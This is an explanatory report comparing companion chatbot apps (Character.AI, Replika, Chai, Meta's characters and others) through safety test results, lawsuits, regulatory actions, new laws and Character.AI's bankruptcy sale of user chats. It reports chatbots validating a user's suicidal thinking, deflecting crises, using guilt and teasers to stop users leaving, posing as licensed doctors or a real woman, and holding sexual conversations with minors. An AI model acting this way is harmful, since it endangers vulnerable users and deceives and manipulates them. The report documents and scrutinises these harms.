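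Two of the simulated users were 13 and 17. Character.AI had announced the end of open-ended chat for minors months before these conversations took place in mid-2026, so the test accounts presumably passed as adult accounts. If so, the results fairly indicate what a teenager who gets past the age check would see.

MIRROR-Eval has a weaker check on its judge, GPT-5.4, than the first test. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but Liao and colleagues do not report comparing GPT-5.4's marks with human ones. Two of the six disagreed with the original definition of substituting for professional care, the behaviour that increased most in the companion apps when a user moved from thoughts to a plan. The researchers later revised the definitions. Marking errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 77% for Replika and 10% for Claude, but they could affect the smaller gap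 between Replika and Character.AI.

### Whether the two tests agree

Character.AI was more harmful than Replika overall in both tests. In MIRROR-Eval, when the user had suicidal thoughts, the three Character.AI characters averaged about 12.6 harmful behaviours per conversation and Replika averaged 6.0. Once the user had a plan, the gap nearly closed, with averages of 19.6 and 18.0. In the first test, Replika also lost its advantage when users announced a dangerous intention.

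Tests have produced different results on how well Replika handles suicidal thoughts. Juneja and Lomidze found no harmful replies in their scenario of active suicidal thoughts, and 6% in a milder one. Each figure is based on only about 32 replies, and neither scenario involved a definite plan. The tests also used different standards. At the stage of suicidal thoughts, the fault GPT-5.4 marked most often in Replika was deflecting or playing down the crisis, and a judge choosing only between "harmful" and "not harmful" may not flag a kind but inadequate reply. Replika may also have changed between the tests.

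A law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, working with the European consumer organisation BEUC, reached the same ranking in hands-on tests in 2026. It said Replika had "strong guardrails" but warned that the app fosters dependency, and it found that Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content without protections. The MIRROR-Eval results suggest that "strong" overstates Replika's safeguards, at least for a user with a plan for suicide.

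### Replies to a goodbye

Companion chatbots can also behave badly when a user who is not in crisis wants to leave. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School tested this on six apps. GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two people classified the chatbot's reply, looking for tactics such as guilt, a teasing promise of something more, or a refusal to let the user go.

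Across 200 goodbyes per app, 57% of Talkie's replies were manipulative, compared with 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, another character app, and zero for Flourish, a wellness app. The difference between Replika and Character.AI could easily be chance, but Talkie's rate is clearly higher than theirs and Chai's is clearly lower. Chai's result shows that a company with thin safeguards against one harm may do comparatively well on another.

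Press reports give two overall figures for how often the apps used the tactics. Tangermann's *Dark Pattern Trap* reports 43%, while Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports 37%. The current version of the study gives 37.4%, and De Freitas still put the share at over one-third in an April webinar, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026). The 37.4% is an average across the five apps that used the tactics, and including Flourish, which did not use them, lowers it to 31%.

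The tactics keep people talking. In an experiment with 1,161 American adults, the researchers' own chatbot answered a goodbye either politely or with one of the tactics. People who got the polite answer stayed for 16 more seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds when the chatbot said it had "one more thing" to say. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did.

### Meta's internal rules

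The best-known evidence about Meta's chatbots is an internal company document of more than 200 pages, which Reuters reported on in August 2025. It set out acceptable behaviour for the chatbots, and allowed them to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

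Meta confirmed the document was authentic. It said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

A permissive rule doesn't show how often the characters had such conversations. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025, in an article that BEUC cites, that Meta's chatbots would talk about sex even with children, but its investigation doesn't give a rate that can be compared with those for Replika and Character.AI.

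No comparable test covers how Chai, Talkie, Nomi or Meta's characters respond to a user in crisis over a long conversation. Chai and Talkie appear only in the goodbye study, and Nomi and Meta's characters appear in none of the three studies.

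## How courts and regulators have treated each company

Courts and regulators have had no comparable tests of all six services. They have mostly considered individual deaths and the companies' own promises and records, and have decided narrower questions than which chatbot is the most dangerous.

### Four legal routes

A family that sues for damages has to persuade a court that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the harm. The family can also demand the company's internal documents during the case. But many such cases settle, which ends the dispute without a ruling on what happened.

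A state can win a consumer-protection case by showing that a company misled the public, for example by presenting a risky app as safe for teenagers. It usually doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a death. If the state wins, a court can impose penalties and order changes to the product. US bankruptcy law freezes most private lawsuits against a bankrupt company but generally lets a state's enforcement case continue. The state can't simply collect any money it wins, though.

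Data-protection authorities, which are strongest in Europe, decide whether a company had a lawful basis for using people's data and explained that use properly, not whether a conversation harmed anyone. They can fine a company or order it to stop processing data, which in practice can shut a chatbot down in a whole country.

Laws written for companion chatbots require companies to take precautions, such as referring a suicidal user to a helpline, and a regulator can enforce them before anyone gets hurt. These laws came after the two deaths that shaped the debate.

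### The Belgian death and Chai

In March 2023 a Belgian widow blamed her husband's suicide on six weeks of conversations with "Eliza", a character on Chai. She spoke anonymously, and La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be* (2023) calls the couple Claire and Pierre. Pierre was a health researcher in his thirties with two young children. Over about two years he had become obsessed with climate change and withdrawn from his family.

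The man's family found his conversations with the chatbot, Eliza, on his computer and phone and showed them to the newspaper. Eliza almost always went along with his reasoning. It told him that his wife and children were dead and promised to stay with him forever. In their last exchange, it asked why he had not acted sooner on his wish to die. When he shared his suicidal thoughts, the chatbot did not try to dissuade him, according to Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*.

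The published excerpts are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they can't establish why Pierre died. Claire was convinced that he would still be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist he saw from time to time agreed. But he had gone through a crisis a year earlier, before he discovered the chatbot. Claire had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him. The earlier crisis makes it hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot, but it doesn't rule out Chai's responsibility, because a chatbot that agrees with everything may be most dangerous to someone who is already unwell. No court or regulator appears to have published a finding on whether Pierre would have lived without it.

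Some coverage went further than the excerpts. A photo caption in Landymore's *Widow Says Man Died by Suicide After Talking to AI Chatbot* describes Eliza as having "repeatedly urged him to kill himself", whereas La Libre described a character that encouraged his worries and did nothing to stop him. La Libre also attributed the chatbot to "ChatGPT technology", but Chai had built it on GPT-J, a free model from the research group EleutherAI.

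Chai's founder told La Libre that his team was working on safety, and the company began showing a message about suicide prevention services to users who expressed suicidal thoughts. Journalists at Vice then tested the app and still got harmful answers about suicide. The Australian findings show that two and a half years later, it was still unclear whether Chai reliably referred such users to help.

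Two complaints followed in Belgium. The lawyer Pierre Dewitte and Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI expert who had met the widow, wrote to the data-protection authority in April 2023. In *Complaint against Chai Research Corp*, they alleged that Chai used conversations to refine its chatbots without saying so in its privacy policy. They also argued that Belgium could decide the case alone, because Chai had no office in the European Union and so no other member state had to take the lead.

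The second complaint went to the economy ministry in June and concerned product safety. The Safe AI Companion Collective's *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023) accuses Chai of failing to warn users about sexual, violent and misleading messages. The app's minimum age was supposedly 17 at the time, but the group wrote that minors of any age could use it. The group also stated as fact that the chatbot had contributed to a suicide, relying only on press reports.

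Belgian authorities opened an investigation in July 2024, 15 months after the first complaint. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a decision, a fine or a damages claim by the family.

### Sewell Setzer and the January 2026 settlement

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a Character.AI character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had marketed a dangerous and untested product to children, and that her son had formed an intense attachment to the character and become isolated. According to the suit, he had expressed suicidal thoughts, and the character later asked him to "come home" to it in his final conversations.

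The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of it proceed, including claims against Google. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, and she allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product. Her ruling helped later plaintiffs, but she did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

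In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states. They did not disclose the terms. The settlement does not establish whether Garcia's allegations are true, because a company may settle either because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost more and expose its internal documents.

Both users who died had become isolated, and both families believed that a character had deepened a crisis instead of interrupting it. The legal outcomes differ mainly because Pierre's case depended on regulators, whereas Garcia sued in a country where product-liability claims are common, and the defendants included one of the world's richest companies.

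### Kentucky and Pennsylvania against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, the month of the settlement, alleging that the company endangered children and broke consumer-protection and other laws. In October an unredacted filing made further allegations public, including that characters had encouraged self-harm and extreme dieting, but no court has established any of the state's claims.

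Pennsylvania's Department of State and State Board of Medicine brought a narrower case in May 2026, over characters that presented themselves as licensed doctors, including psychiatrists. One claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and to be registered with Britain's General Medical Council. The state doesn't need to show that anyone followed bad advice, which should make the case easier to prove than a wrongful-death claim. The company's best defence is probably that users write the characters and that the app labels them as fictional. It is for the court to decide whether such a label is enough when the character insists that it is a doctor.

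In August 2025, the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had misleadingly presented chatbots as mental health support. An investigation is weaker evidence than a lawsuit because the state may end it without accusing anyone.

### Replika, Meta, Nomi and Talkie

Replika has received the clearest adverse finding of the six. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and the lack of an age check. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. The Garante concluded that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice and, at the time of the 2023 order, had no system for verifying age. It also found shortcomings in the age checks Luka added later, and opened a separate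 inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

The Garante's decision on Replika followed an investigation, so it carries more weight than an untested complaint. But it concerned data and age checks, and the Garante did not have to decide how harmful Replika's conversations were. In the United States, advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in January 2025 to investigate Replika's marketing. The request appears to have had no public result.

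Action over Meta's characters began mainly after Reuters reported on the company's internal chat rules in August 2025. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry within days. Then 44 attorneys general sent AI companies a letter warning about harm to children, which cited both the Meta rules and the lawsuits over Character.AI, according to BABL AI's *California AG to AI Industry*. Such a letter has no legal force, but it makes it harder for a company to argue later that it didn't know of the risk.

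New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, filed in 2023 before AI Studio launched, is mainly about child exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. The case revealed internal documents about minors' access to Meta's AI characters, but its outcome is not a verdict on the characters.

The death of a 76-year-old man has also raised questions about Meta's characters. Thongbue Wongbandue, who had been having episodes of confusion, died in March 2025 after falling on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was a real woman and had given him an address. Age checks alone don't protect vulnerable adults like him.

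There appears to be no public lawsuit or fine over Nomi's or Talkie's companion chatbots, though Nomi had to answer the Australian regulator's notice. Film studios sued Talkie's owner, MiniMax, in 2025, but that suit concerns copyright and the company's video generator. Talkie also disappeared from Apple's US App Store, but that isn't evidence of legal action.

### Who received the FTC's orders

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test, monitor and make money from companion chatbots, and how they limit the effects on children. The orders went to Character Technologies, Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to the makers of Replika, Chai, Nomi or Talkie.

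The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they are not accusations, though recipients must answer them. A company's absence from the list doesn't mean the FTC thought it safe. The list favours large companies and includes several makers of general-purpose assistants. No report or enforcement case from this inquiry appears to be public yet, which is unsurprising because a similar FTC study of social media ran from December 2020 until its report in September 2024.

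### Laws written for companion chatbots

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Australia's codes, which also cover other online services, began to apply to companion chatbots in March 2026.

| | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours; detect suicidal messages and refer users to help | State attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
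| California | Disclose that the chatbot is AI where users could be misled; publish and follow a suicide protocol; give known minors a break reminder every three hours and take steps against sexual content | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Australia | Check ages, or prevent the chatbot from producing pornography and other restricted material, including content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | eSafety; up to A$49.5 million |

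California defines companion chatbots as systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so calling a product entertainment doesn't exclude it. All six services seem to fit wherever they serve Californians, and some general-purpose assistants may too.

New York's definition is narrower, covering only systems designed to simulate a continuing relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and discussing personal matters. Replika and Nomi fit it most clearly. It probably also covers Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and Meta's characters, but a company could argue that a particular character does not do all three.

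The Australian codes classify services by type and by the material they can produce. They cover any of the six services that Australians can use, though Meta's apps fall under separate parts for social media and messaging. Chai says it had ended free access in Australia by the day before the codes took effect. The codes may have prompted that change, but similar restrictions began in other countries in January.

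These laws also leave a gap for minors who lie about their age. California's extra protections apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so a company that accepts any birth date may owe a 15-year-old who claims to be 19 only what it owes an adult. The suicide protocol covers users of all ages. MIRROR-Eval found in mid-2026 that Replika and three Character.AI characters seldom referred suicidal users to help. If they respond the same way to users in New York or California, they may be breaking the law there. The test doesn't show whether they do, because most of its researchers worked in Singapore and the apps may respond differently by location.

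### The dispute over Character.AI's chats

Character.AI's bankruptcy has raised the question of what happens to the conversations when the company is sold, which none of these laws was mainly designed to address. Two days after the filing, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale had to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for a buyer. The draft contract that the company filed on 5 November contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). Under the draft, attorney general investigations also did not count as a "material adverse effect" on the business.

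On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of the Character.AI platform. They had also objected to the separate licence for Disney (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*). They counted more than 21 million US accounts, of which over 2.1 million, or about one in ten, were registered to minors. Minors probably opened more accounts than that, since some will have given an adult's birth date. Both figures are for accounts, not active users.

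The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) gives the grounds for opposing the sale. The data include sexual conversations, confessions to "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders, IP addresses, and risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour deletion requests. Character.AI had told users in that policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Federal law also bars companies from sharing data about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

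The coalition asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale and to add protections for users. It also asked the court to reject the first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, and the $350,000 fee that bidder would receive if another buyer won. Character.AI had tried to keep the bidder's backer confidential, arguing that disclosure could reveal its investment strategy (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge allowed the bid to open the auction if the company named the backer (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

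Character.AI replied on 2 December, after the auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the data would move with the platform so that users could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or the associated data.

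This concedes a good part of what the states wanted, but their filing also covers chats that people wrote while they were minors. Someone who joined at 15 and is now 19 has an adult account, so the company's promise may not protect her old conversations. The promise doesn't protect adults' sensitive chats either. The buyer says it is committed to Character.AI's privacy standards, but a general commitment is hard to enforce, so users need a binding term in the contract or the court's order.

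### Whether legal action tracks danger

Character.AI has faced more known lawsuits over companion chatbots than the other five companies, but this does not show that it was the most dangerous. A count of lawsuits leaves out the fine Replika received and the death linked to Chai almost a year before Sewell Setzer's.

Character.AI did worse than Replika overall in the tests, which gives the argument some support, but the tests can't show that Character.AI was the worst of the six.

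Size explains some of the difference in how many lawsuits the companies face. Suppose every service drew an average of one family lawsuit for every 4 million monthly users. A service with 20 million users would average five lawsuits. A service with 2 million users that was equally dangerous per user would average half a lawsuit and have about a 60% chance of facing none. Publicity would widen the gap, because one prominent case helps other families recognise a similar pattern and find a lawyer.

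Character.AI's many young users also help explain the legal attention it has received. The company accepted 13-year-olds, while Replika, Chai and Nomi officially excluded minors. A death or injury involving a child is more likely to lead to a lawsuit and draw an attorney general's attention. But admitting children was the company's choice, and it made the product more dangerous by exposing more vulnerable people to the same characters. Character.AI could therefore have caused the most harm in total without having the most harmful conversations.

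The location of a company's users probably affects its legal treatment more than where the company is based. Character.AI, Replika, Chai and Nomi are all run by American companies, but Chai's best-known case arose in Belgium and Character.AI's in Florida.

Google's involvement gave families a defendant that could pay damages, which Character.AI might not have been able to do while losing millions of dollars a month. That helps explain the private lawsuits, but not why Kentucky and Pennsylvania pursued Character.AI. A defendant's wealth also isn't enough to attract such claims, since Meta is very rich too and has faced far fewer known lawsuits over its AI characters.
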